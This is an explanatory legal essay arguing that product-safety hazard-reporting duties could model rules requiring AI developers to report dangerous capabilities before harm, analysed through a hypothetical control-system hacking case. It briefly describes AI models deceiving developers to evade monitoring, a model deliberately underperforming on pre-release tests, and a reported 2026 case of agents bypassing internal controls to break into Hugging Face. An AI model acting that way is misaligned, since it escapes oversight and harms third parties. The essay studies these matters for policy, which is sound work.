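# Product-safety duties to report hazards before injury, as models for reporting AI capabilities

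## Reporting an injury, reporting a hazard and reporting a capability

A company that sells consumer products in the United States, the European Union or Canada must tell a regulator when it learns that a product is dangerous, even if the product has never injured anyone. This is a hazard-reporting duty, and its trigger (the fact or information that brings the duty into force) is a danger in the product. Much other safety reporting falls under incident-reporting duties, which require a company to report an event that has already happened, often one that caused harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandatory reporting generally applies to serious harm. For example, hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain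 accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration.

Most laws on AI incidents also require a report only after harm or some listed event. A developer may therefore discover that a model already in public use can do something dangerous, yet have no duty to report it. Product-safety law is an obvious place to look for a remedy, because since the 1970s it has required American companies to report hazards even if no one has been injured. How much of it can apply to AI depends on how closely a dangerous capability resembles a dangerous product.

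### Four things a law can make reportable

Aroma Housewares, a Californian company, distributed between 30,000 and 40,000 electric juicers in the United States. Each had a sharp metal grater that spun at high speed behind a plastic cover, and some of them blew apart. The government later sued the company for failing to report the danger, and Judge Kozinski (2004) described the facts in *United States of America v. Mirama Enterprises, Inc*. One injury was to a woman who went to hospital by ambulance, stayed overnight and suffered permanent damage to her fingers, hand and arm. Customers also described pieces flying as far as eight feet. If a juicer bursts and the pieces hit nobody, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The hazard is whatever weakness made the juicers burst, and it was also present in thousands that had not burst.

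A law can also require a manufacturer to report what its product can do. Suppose Aroma's engineers had found that the juicer's motor could drive a metal-cutting disc that another firm had just begun to sell. The juicer would have no fault as a juicer, and perhaps no customer would have tried the disc, but the engineers would know something about their product that neither its buyers nor the regulator knew.

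Suppose an AI model writes and runs computer code for its users. If it sends a wrong command to a chemical plant's controller and a worker is burned, that is an injury to report. If the plant's operator cancels the command in time, that is a near miss. The model's tendency to run risky commands without asking first is a hazard, and every copy of the model has it. A test result showing that the model can break into plant controllers when asked is a capability finding. A capability finding is information that a released model can do something dangerous, obtained before anyone has used that ability to cause harm.

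It is harder to separate a hazard from a capability. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into stages. A hazard is a condition of the system, a "situation" is a hazard exposed to the outside world, and near misses and harm events come after that. Their scheme has no separate category for capabilities. A dangerous capability could be classed as a hazard, because it can lead to harm through the same stages. But unlike a juicer's tendency to burst, a dangerous capability can also be useful. A plant's own security staff would pay for the ability to find vulnerabilities in its control software. Whether that ability endangers the public depends on who can access it and what stands in their way, which are mostly facts about the model's surroundings.

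Product regulators have dealt with somewhat similar objects. *Product Recalls* (Schwartz and Adler, 1984) describes long-tailed kites made of aluminized polyester, which could give the flyer an electric shock if they became entangled in high-voltage lines. None had done so. The kites flew well, and the danger came from what they could do in contact with something else. The American regulator eventually banned them. The comparison is limited because no kite flyer wants the shock, whereas the worry about an AI model is often that somebody will want the harm it can do.

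### The American and European duties

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in October 1972. The Act created a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. The agency does this through monitoring, research, investigations, standard-setting and enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018). By its own count, CPSC covers about 15,000 types of product used in homes, schools and recreation.

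Section 15(b) of the Act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report hazards. A company must "immediately inform the Commission" once it has information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard (one that puts the public at substantial risk of injury), or exposes people to an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. In its guidance for businesses, CPSC tells companies that suspect a danger to report it even if they have heard of no injuries: "The law does not require injury or harm to have occurred." The guidance also lists duties that do depend on events. Companies must report certain incidents in which a child chokes on a small part of a toy, and manufacturers and importers must report certain lawsuits.

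The EU counterpart is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually known as the General Product Safety Regulation. A manufacturer that has reason to believe, from information in its possession, that it has put a dangerous product on the market must immediately correct the problem, warn consumers and inform the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that member states designate to check that products on sale comply with the rules. It informs them through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. A "dangerous product" is any product that fails the legal definition of a safe one. A separate article requires manufacturers to report accidents in which a product caused death or serious harm to health. A manufacturer can therefore have a duty to report a hazard even when it has no accident to report.

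### Why legislators wanted reports before injury

The American law grew out of the deaths and injuries counted by the National Commission on Product Safety, which Congress had set up to study household products. In June 1970 the commission reported that accidents connected with these products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. At the hearing that followed, published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), its chairman, Arnold Elkind, said the commission had rejected government testing of every product before sale as needlessly expensive. He also accepted that some dangerous products would get through careful design and testing, so a regulator would have to identify them quickly once they were on the market.

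Elkind himself proposed a clearinghouse for injury data, with hospitals supplying the cases. This would have given some early warning, but only after people had ended up in hospital. The committee's chairman, Senator Warren Magnuson, wanted the new agency to do "the preventive work, not after it happens". Elkind's list of six main powers for the agency did not include requiring companies to report. Congress still put a reporting duty in the 1972 Act, and when CPSC (1974) issued the first detailed rules, a spokesman called them unprecedented in the history of consumer protection. Companies had been following the draft rules informally since the previous August, and had sent in 82 notices covering more than 12 million individual products.

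Part of the case for such a duty is that the maker usually learns of a problem first. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, which carries the CPSC's advice to businesses, says company reports are valuable because firms often know of a safety problem long before the regulator does. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of consumers who had had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. Schwartz and Adler call manufacturers the CPSC's most important source and say that roughly 60 percent of its defect recalls began with a section 15(b) report. That figure somewhat overstates how readily companies came forward, because many of them reported only after the agency had written to them about accidents it had learned of elsewhere.

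The other part concerns the units already in people's homes. Aroma argued that it had failed to report at most 23 juicers, one for each customer who complained. Kozinski disagreed, reasoning that an exploded juicer is no longer much of a danger because nobody will use it again, and that the explosions matter only for what they show about identical machines still in use. On this view an injury is evidence, and a laboratory test can supply the same evidence without anyone being hurt. Kozinski noted that the agency's regulations list test reports and quality control data among the information that can trigger the duty. If only complaints counted, he added, a company would have no incentive to report what it learned from its own testing.

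Acting on such evidence before anyone gets hurt is ordinary practice. Schwartz and Adler list recalls of a hot pot that could electrocute its user, a scuba regulator that could cut off a diver's air and a crossbow that could fire by itself, all with no reported injuries. Acting quickly also matters because owners respond less often to recalls of older products.

Both reasons apply to AI, with adjustments. A developer sees its own test results and much of how customers use its model, so it will often be the first to know of a hazard. But Wei and Heim point out that outside experts may be the only people able to discover some hazards, and that knowledge of AI problems may be spread across the many firms that build on a model. As for units already sold, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, which a juicer company could not do. If the developer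 has published the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

### Why abilities come to light after release

Wei and Heim warn against relying on a developer's tests before release to show what a model can do. Audits before release may not prevent every incident, and new capabilities may emerge unexpectedly once a model is in use. This can happen without any change to the weights, because what a model achieves also depends on the tools and instructions people give it, and tests before release cover only some of the possible combinations.

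Tools make the most visible difference to what a model can do. A model without tools can only produce text, so it may describe a likely flaw in a program but cannot check whether the flaw is real. With a system that runs code and a working copy of the program, the same model can try an attack, read the error message, correct itself and try again. Instructions also matter. Telling a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers can raise its score on problems it otherwise gets wrong, and users keep finding such techniques for as long as a model is available.

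Further testing can reveal an ability even when nothing else has changed. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding at a difficult task on each independent attempt. A team that makes 20 attempts before release has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any success, since 1 − 0.995²⁰ is roughly 0.095. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is above 99 percent. The first team can honestly write that it never saw the model succeed, but an attacker who makes many more attempts will find that it does. Aroma was in a similar position when it tested its juicers after receiving complaints and could not make them fail.

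More attempts reveal an ability that the model had all along, whereas a new tool may create a combination that did not exist at release. In the second case, the developer could say that its original assessment was right when it was written. The difference may matter in deciding whether to blame the developer, but it matters much less to the people at risk.

### The test case

Suppose a developer publishes a risk assessment and releases a model to the public. Four months later, its staff give the model new tools and find that it can discover and exploit flaws in industrial control software without guidance from a human expert. This software operates valves, pumps and circuit breakers in waterworks, power stations and factories. The software's maker has not found these flaws, so no repair exists. Nobody has used the model in this way, and the developer stated in its published risk assessment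 that the model could not do it.

No injury or near miss has occurred, so a law that requires a report only after one of them would not apply. Whether there is a hazard is debatable, because the model works as its developer intended and the same skill would help a water company find its own weak points. Yet the plants and the firms that write their software, which are best placed to prepare, don't know they need to. An early report could alert them, but it would need more careful handling than a report about a juicer because, as Wei and Heim note, sharing information about security vulnerabilities carries its own risks.

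Each fact in the case matters. If the staff had made the discovery before release, the developer could have held the model back and exposed no one. If an attacker had already used the model to shut down a pumping station, there would be an incident to report. If the risk assessment had predicted the ability, the finding would have added little to what outsiders could already read. But the assessment did not predict it, so anyone who relies on that document is relying on a statement that the developer's staff now know to be false.

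## Why current AI laws miss a capability found before any harm

The developer in the test case would first have to check California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

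None of these laws would require the developer to report its finding. California came close to a rule that might have. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to require a report when a model first reached a dangerous capability threshold, but by September the bill no longer contained that provision.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in an online collection of AI laws, sets it out, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

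- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Act then lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights, including theft or tampering, that results in death or bodily injury. The test case does not qualify, because nobody has stolen anything and the staff who made the discovery were authorized to use the model. Even if a thief copied the weights a week later, and the developer knew that a criminal had a tool for breaking into waterworks, this part of the definition would not require a report until somebody died or was injured.

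Another kind is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. The Act sets no separate minimum for this harm. On a strict reading, the risk materializes only once casualties pass 50 or damage passes $1 billion. A looser reading would include smaller harm from an attack that could have passed either threshold. The test case doesn't qualify on either reading, because the model has harmed no one.

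It is also doubtful that the finding reveals a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. The model can exploit control software without expert guidance, but an attacker would still choose the target and might approve each step. If that counts as meaningful human oversight, the attack falls outside the cyberattack part of the definition, however many people it injures. The weapons part is broader because it covers a model that only helps a person.

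Loss of control of a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. Here the model did what its testers asked and injured nobody.

The remaining kind of incident, deception, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The model in the test case hid nothing, so this kind of incident did not occur either.

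The answer could change if the model had recognized the developer's pre-release tests and deliberately done badly on them. That is arguably deception that subverts monitoring, and the exception for tests would probably not apply, because those tests were meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. If the finding also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have 15 days to report it. If the earlier tests missed the ability only because the testers had fewer tools, the developer need not report anything, even though the waterworks are just as exposed. Legislators had some reason to single out deception, since a model that hides one ability casts doubt on all its other test results. Still, this part of the Act shows that California was willing to require a report based on evidence of increased risk alone.

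### How the capability trigger disappeared

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety measures before a model's release. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a working group of experts. SB 53 was meant to put the group's June 2025 report into effect.

The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly in July 2025 had a much wider reporting duty than the final Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, sets out the text. The bill then had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", which covered a model's capacity to do any of four things, including "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Unauthorized access to model weights and deception of the developer were both reportable whether or not an injury followed, and the deception did not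 have to be shown to increase catastrophic risk.

The committee objected that this still left out capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that developers decide in advance will call for extra precautions. Developers were already using them. The analysis quotes Google's report, published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. It also quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee wanted such thresholds in the law partly because outside experts could test models against them and check the developers' reports.

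Wiener agreed to two linked changes. The first would require developers to publish their thresholds, explain how they tested for them and state what they would do if a model reached one. The second would add a fifth item to the list of critical safety incidents, "Attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" from the developer's own protocol. This item would cover only the first time a model reached a given threshold.

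This item might well have covered the test case. If the developer's protocol had set a threshold for attacking industrial systems without expert help and the model had reached it, the developer would have had 15 days under that version to tell the Attorney General, even if no one had used the model for an attack. However, the words "for the first time" left it unclear whether each new model that reached the same level would need its own report or whether one report would cover them all. And a developer that had set no relevant threshold, or a very high one, would have had nothing to report.

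By September 5 the fifth item had gone, and the remaining four had become narrower or, in one case, depended on a narrower definition.

| Subject | July 2025 text with agreed amendments | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm when a catastrophic risk materializes | Same, but with a narrower definition of the risk |
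| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or property loss | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside a test designed to provoke it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Capability thresholds | First time a threshold is attained | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks that count towards catastrophic risk | Those a model conducts or assists in | Those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |

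The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), dated September 11, lists thirteen changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. One was "the collapsing of the definition of 'dangerous capabilities' into the definition of 'catastrophic risk.'" Another limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The committee did not list the loss of the threshold item, which was the most important change for a capability finding.

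Merging the definitions changed the substance of the bill. The July version defined a dangerous capability as something a model was able to do, which a developer can establish in a laboratory. The corresponding list in the final Act describes what a model does during an incident. The Act still deals with future risks, and it still requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. But no provision specifically requires them to tell the state when a model already on the market reaches one of those thresholds.

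One of the Act's opening findings seems inconsistent with this result. The finding, which legislators added after July, states that reports of critical safety incidents help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The fifth item would have covered such capabilities. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) from FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker.

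### Other duties that might apply in California

A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer in the test case did that four months ago. Giving staff new tools in a laboratory is not a release. If the company later offered those tools to customers, it might have to publish a new assessment, depending on whether the change was substantial. The Act leaves developers to describe how they decide this.

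Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The ability was found during internal testing, so a cautious developer might mention it in that summary. But the danger comes from what customers could do with the released model, which is not obviously a risk from internal use, and the next summary could be nearly three months away.

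The ban on false statements is a better fit. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The published assessment was presumably honest when the developer wrote it. If the risk meets the Act's definition, repeating the assessment to a customer today would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether leaving the old document online violates the ban, because the Act prohibits making a false statement but does not expressly require anyone to correct one that has become false.

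An employee may be free to report a capability that the company does not have to disclose. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies before any harm has occurred. But this would be an odd way for California to learn about the capability in the waterworks example, because it depends on one person being willing to go over their managers' heads. The final bill also removed protection for contractors, who often do this kind of testing.

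Federal law does not fill the gap. The Reuters article *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American requirement for developers to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and every state requires companies to give notice of certain personal data breaches, but the test case involves neither. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety by concealing known dangers, which might help if the developer kept relying on its old assessment. But this power punishes deception after the fact and creates no duty to report. A bill before Congress would require reports of dangerous AI behavior.

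### New York and Illinois

New York started with broader wording too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says that first version required developers to report "safety incidents", which included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm as well as events in which it had. A test result might have counted, but Mondaq's examples, such as a model acting without a user's request or somebody gaining unauthorized access to its weights, are all things that have gone wrong.

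That wording never took effect. When Hochul signed the bill, she announced an agreement with the legislature to replace much of it, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The replacement, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It covers the same four kinds of incident and also requires death or bodily injury for stolen weights and for loss of control. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

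New York requires faster reports. A frontier developer must notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Hochul's original memo lacked the second trigger and would have started the reporting period only when the developer reached its own conclusion. But the second trigger still requires a reasonable belief that one of the four kinds of incident has already happened, and the developer in the test case has no reason to believe that.

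Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, reports that most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the duties on published frameworks and independent audits starting later. The audit requirement is the first in an American state AI law. Before passage, the bill already used California's casualty and damage figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the final Act's core requirements, including the duty to report critical safety incidents, as substantially the same as those of California and New York. The test case should therefore have the same result in Illinois. Large developers must send their reports to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according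 to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

As of December 5, 2026, only one of the three triggers, California's, is in force. From January 2027, a large developer will also face two shorter deadlines, but it will be reporting much the same events.

### Serious incidents in Europe and the Hugging Face break-in

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold for harm. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death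 is enough, and so is a wrecked pumping station, even if nobody is hurt. Finding a capability in a test leads to none of these outcomes, so this definition misses it too. EU product law, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report a dangerous product, such as a faulty toaster, even if it hasn't injured anyone.

A case in 2026 tested all of these definitions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Merken and Scarcella report that outside researchers have since identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

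The Hugging Face break-in was an event rather than a capability finding, because the agents actually entered another company's systems. A law that required reports of every serious AI incident could cover it without mentioning capabilities. The case tests how bad an event must be before California requires a report.

Current law appears to cover this incident very poorly. Reuters mentions no deaths or injuries, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and a compromise of one company's infrastructure falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception provision could apply. That would depend on whether the agents used deceptive techniques or got through without them, whether they did so during a test designed to provoke such behavior, and whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the bill's July 2025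 text, loss of control was also reportable if it caused damage to property, including intangible property, so a costly intrusion into someone else's computers might have qualified.

If an actual break-in can fall below the threshold, a laboratory demonstration of the ability to commit one has little chance of reaching it. Even if California lowered its threshold for events enough to include every such break-in, the developer in the test case would still have nothing to report.

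### The argument for waiting until there is harm

Trade groups objected to SB 53 mainly because they thought its terms were too uncertain. One of them, the Chamber of Progress, told the committee in July 2025 that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Competent people disagree about how dangerous a model is because they have to forecast harm, whereas a death or an injury has already happened. A company that faces penalties for failing to report (up to $1 million for each violation under the final Act) can fairly expect to know in advance what it must report.

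A vague trigger may also produce speculative reports. If developers report every worrying test result to protect themselves, a small state office may struggle to find the serious ones. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations pointed out that ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack", so a law that treats such assistance as a dangerous capability may cover much that is not new. They wanted the law to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

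The associations also complained about the burden of reporting. When other firms have modified a developer's model or built it into their own products, the developer may not control the system involved or know much about it. Establishing the facts may also take more than 15 days. In September the associations added that reports on catastrophic risk would interest criminals and foreign governments, so the Office of Emergency Services would have to guard them well.

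These objections were to the bill in general, and the July letters responded to a version that did not yet contain the threshold item. They apply less to that item than to the rest of the bill. Under the item, the developer would have written the threshold, chosen the test and published both in advance. Its duty to report would have been more certain than under the surviving deception provision, which requires a company to judge whether its model's behavior demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe. The item would also have produced few speculative reports, because a developer would have reported only when a model first reached a level that the developer itself had described as dangerous.

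Harm is also an uncertain trigger for reporting. If a pumping station fails, its operator may take weeks to discover that an attack caused the failure and may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer already has its own test result, but it then has to decide whether its model "materially contributed" to the damage, using evidence that mostly other people hold.

The companies already do most of the work that reporting would require. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, told the committee that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, including evaluating risks as their models become more capable. Notifying the state when a test shows that a model has reached a threshold would add little to the cost of the test. The threshold item did not require companies to search continually for new capabilities in every released model,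 which would be much more expensive.

The security concern is more serious, particularly in the test case, where the finding involves flaws that nobody has repaired. The working group advised handling specific vulnerabilities carefully and giving advance notice to those who can fix them. The concern is a reason to restrict what a report contains and who sees it, but a weak reason to have no report, since California already collects confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and exempts them from its public records law.

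The main reply to the trade groups is that, with a trigger based on harm, the state learns of a danger too late to prevent the first disaster. The Office of Emergency Services exists to prepare for disasters, and if 50 people have died, it will probably have heard from hospitals and fire crews long before the developer's report arrives. The report may help explain the disaster and prevent another, but it cannot warn the first victims. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting to protect the public, although he also wanted any regulation to rest on evidence of what AI systems can do, which capability findings provide.

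A better objection to the threshold item, which the trade groups had little reason to raise, is that a company that chooses its own threshold for reporting a model can avoid reports by setting it high or describing it loosely. A precise and cautious developer would then report more often than a careless competitor. Product-safety law avoids this problem because manufacturers don't decide what counts as a dangerous product, but the law has to rely instead on the kind of general standards the trade groups feared.

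## What product law makes reportable, and how serious it must be

Legislators can't list every way a product might hurt somebody, so product-safety laws describe danger in general terms and leave companies to apply them first. An American company must judge whether its product has a "defect" or creates an "unreasonable risk". A European company must judge whether its product is "dangerous", and a Canadian company must judge whether it has learned of an "incident", which can include some things that haven't happened yet. Whether such duties could cover the waterworks finding depends largely on how each law treats a product like a kitchen knife, the standard example of something that is dangerous and useful for the same reason.

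### The four grounds in section 15(b)

Section 15(b), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has four grounds. A company must report a product that, on a reasonable reading of its information:

- breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary standard on which CPSC has relied instead of a rule;
- breaks any other rule, standard or ban that CPSC enforces;
- contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard;
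- creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

The company may stay silent only if it actually knows that CPSC already has adequate information.

The two grounds about broken rules require little judgment because a company must report the breach whether or not it thinks the product is dangerous. They would not apply to the test case, because CPSC has no rule limiting a model's ability to attack control software. The threshold item that California dropped would have worked similarly, except that each developer would have written its own rule.

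A company that complies with a mandatory standard must still report a dangerous defect, though CPSC takes that compliance into account when it decides what corrective action to require. By analogy, a developer that had fully followed its published safety framework could still have something to report.

### Why a sharp knife has no defect

CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, the regulation that interprets section 15(b), sets out a two-step test for whether a company must report a defect. A company first decides whether its information reasonably suggests a defect. If so, it decides whether that defect could create a substantial product hazard.

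A defect is, at a minimum, a fault or flaw that makes a product weak or inadequate or causes it to fail, which is the dictionary definition and clearly covers the bursting juicer. A product made exactly as designed can also be defective if the design presents a risk of injury, and so can one with poor packaging, warnings or instructions. CPSC's examples include running shoes that can injure muscles or tendons over the long distances they are marketed for, and a power tool sold without adequate warnings, even though nobody has reported an injury. CPSC also counts a garage exhaust fan that doesn't start when carbon monoxide builds up, as it should. The fan is defective even if nobody knows why it fails, because people rely on it.

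CPSC then gives a knife as an example of a dangerous product without a defect. Its sharpness can seriously injure someone, but it is not a defect, because a knife has to be sharp to be useful and its usefulness outweighs the risk.

A product can be defective even when the feature that makes it dangerous also provides its benefit. CPSC gives the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material, like the ones it eventually banned. It accepts that the material makes the kite beautiful as well as dangerous, but it calls this a design defect, unlike the knife's sharpness. CPSC does not explain the difference, but its list of factors suggests an explanation. It considers how useful and how necessary the product is, what kind of injury it could cause and to whom, how obvious the danger is, whether warnings reduce it, and how foreseeable consumer misuse is. A knife has to be sharp to be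 useful to a cook, and everybody knows that knives cut, whereas a kite can be pretty without conducting electricity, and few people expect it to.

The ability in the test case resembles the knife's edge, because the same skills that let the model exploit control software make it useful to the people who defend that software. Since the model hasn't failed at anything, its developer could argue with some force that the ability is not a defect, however many people it puts at risk, and that the defect ground therefore doesn't require a report.

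That argument is weaker for an ability with little lawful use. Few customers need instructions for making a nerve agent, so there is little usefulness to weigh against the risk. The ability may come from a general knowledge of chemistry, which many customers do need. But if the developer can block the dangerous requests and lose little else, the model can be useful without the dangerous part, and it begins to resemble the kite.

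Even in the waterworks example, the comparison with a knife is imperfect, because a knife's danger is obvious and limited to people within reach. The operators of the plants at risk don't know that the model can break into their systems, and the developer has said in a published assessment that it can't. The model could also be found defective because of that false assessment, just as the shoes and the power tool are defective because of what their makers told buyers or failed to tell them. But while a better warning on a power tool protects the person who reads it, a warning that a model can break into waterworks would protect none of the model's users and would encourage a few of them to try it.

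A failed safeguard, such as CPSC's exhaust fan, fits the ordinary meaning of "defect" much better than a surprising skill does. Suppose the developer had advertised that its model was trained to refuse requests to attack industrial systems, but its staff then found that it often complied. The public would be relying on a refusal that doesn't work. In the test case, however, the developer made a claim about what its model could do but none about what it would refuse to do, so it has no failed safeguard to report.

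A company need not report if its information does not reasonably support the conclusion that a defect exists. The company makes this judgment itself, which is a problem because it is likely to think well of its own product. CPSC urges companies to report if they are in doubt, and it can later disagree with a company that did not report, but only about products it has heard of.

### How serious a defect must be

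A company must report a defect only if it "could create" a substantial product hazard. The word "could" sets this threshold well below the one for a compulsory recall. Under the U.S. Code, CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund only after offering a hearing and deciding that the product does present a substantial product hazard. The company may deny in its report that anything is wrong. As CPSC points out, a company that has just discovered a defect ordinarily doesn't know how many people are exposed to it or how likely or serious an injury would be. If the duty to report began only when those facts were clear, it would often not begin until injuries had revealed them.

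The statute lists three factors that can each make a risk substantial (the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk) and allows for others. Under "pattern", CPSC considers the source of the defect, such as the design or the instructions, and the conditions in which it appears. Even one defective product can create a substantial risk if the possible injury is serious or likely, though a few products that could cause only slight injuries, and rarely, ordinarily do not. CPSC also considers how many units consumers still have.

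A risk is severe if the possible injury is serious, likely, or both. An unlikely death or a frequent minor injury can therefore qualify. To judge likelihood, CPSC considers the injuries already reported, how people use and misuse the product, and whether the people exposed include children, older people or people with disabilities.

The test case would easily pass this step if it reached it. Every copy of the model has the same ability, which appears whenever somebody supplies the right tools, and a public model may have millions of users. An attack on a waterworks or a power station could kill people, which is enough under the CPSC's factors even if an attack is unlikely. The obstacle in American product law is that the ability must count as a "defect". California's SB 53 does not require a defect, but the size of the harm it requires is an obstacle.

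CPSC can also decide in advance that having or lacking a particular characteristic counts as a substantial product hazard, so that no one has to argue about whether a product is defective. The statute allows this only for characteristics that are readily observable and that voluntary standards already address effectively, with most companies complying. A regulator could keep a similar list of AI capabilities but would probably need different conditions, because a newly discovered capability may take weeks of testing to observe and no established standard will cover it.

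### Unreasonable risk without a defect

As written, the fourth ground means a company must report an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death even if it finds no defect in the product. The statute doesn't mention defects in this ground and separates it from the defect ground with "or". CPSC's regulation also covers it in a separate section, with its own factors. CPSC tells companies whose products depart from certain voluntary standards to consider whether the departure is a defect or creates an unreasonable risk, which would make little sense if every unreasonable risk required a defect.

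CPSC interprets "serious injury" broadly. It presumes that an injury is serious if it is a fracture, a concussion or a cut that needs stitches, or if it keeps someone away from work or school for more than a day. Knives cause many cuts that need stitches, so whether a risk must be reported depends mostly on whether it is "unreasonable". To judge this, a company should weigh the usefulness of the product, or of its risky aspect, against how many people are exposed, how bad the injury could be and how likely it is. It should also consider the state of the art, whether alternative designs exist and whether it could feasibly eliminate the risk.

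These last considerations count against the developer in the test case. Nobody can make a blade that cuts bread but not fingers, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers may be able to block requests aimed at control software, or offer the full ability only to customers it has checked, such as water companies. If that would remove most of the danger and keep most of the usefulness, the risk of not doing it is hard to defend as reasonable. The same reasoning has an odd result when the developer has published the model's weights. The danger is greater because anyone can use the model without supervision, but the developer can do less to eliminate it, which makes the risk look more reasonable on this factor.

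Likelihood is the hardest part to judge. The developer would have to estimate the chance that a criminal finds the ability and uses it before someone fixes the flawed software. CPSC expects a report, even if the developer is uncertain, when a reasonable person could conclude from the available information that the product creates an unreasonable risk. This ground fits the test case best of the four, and a cautious developer subject to it would probably report.

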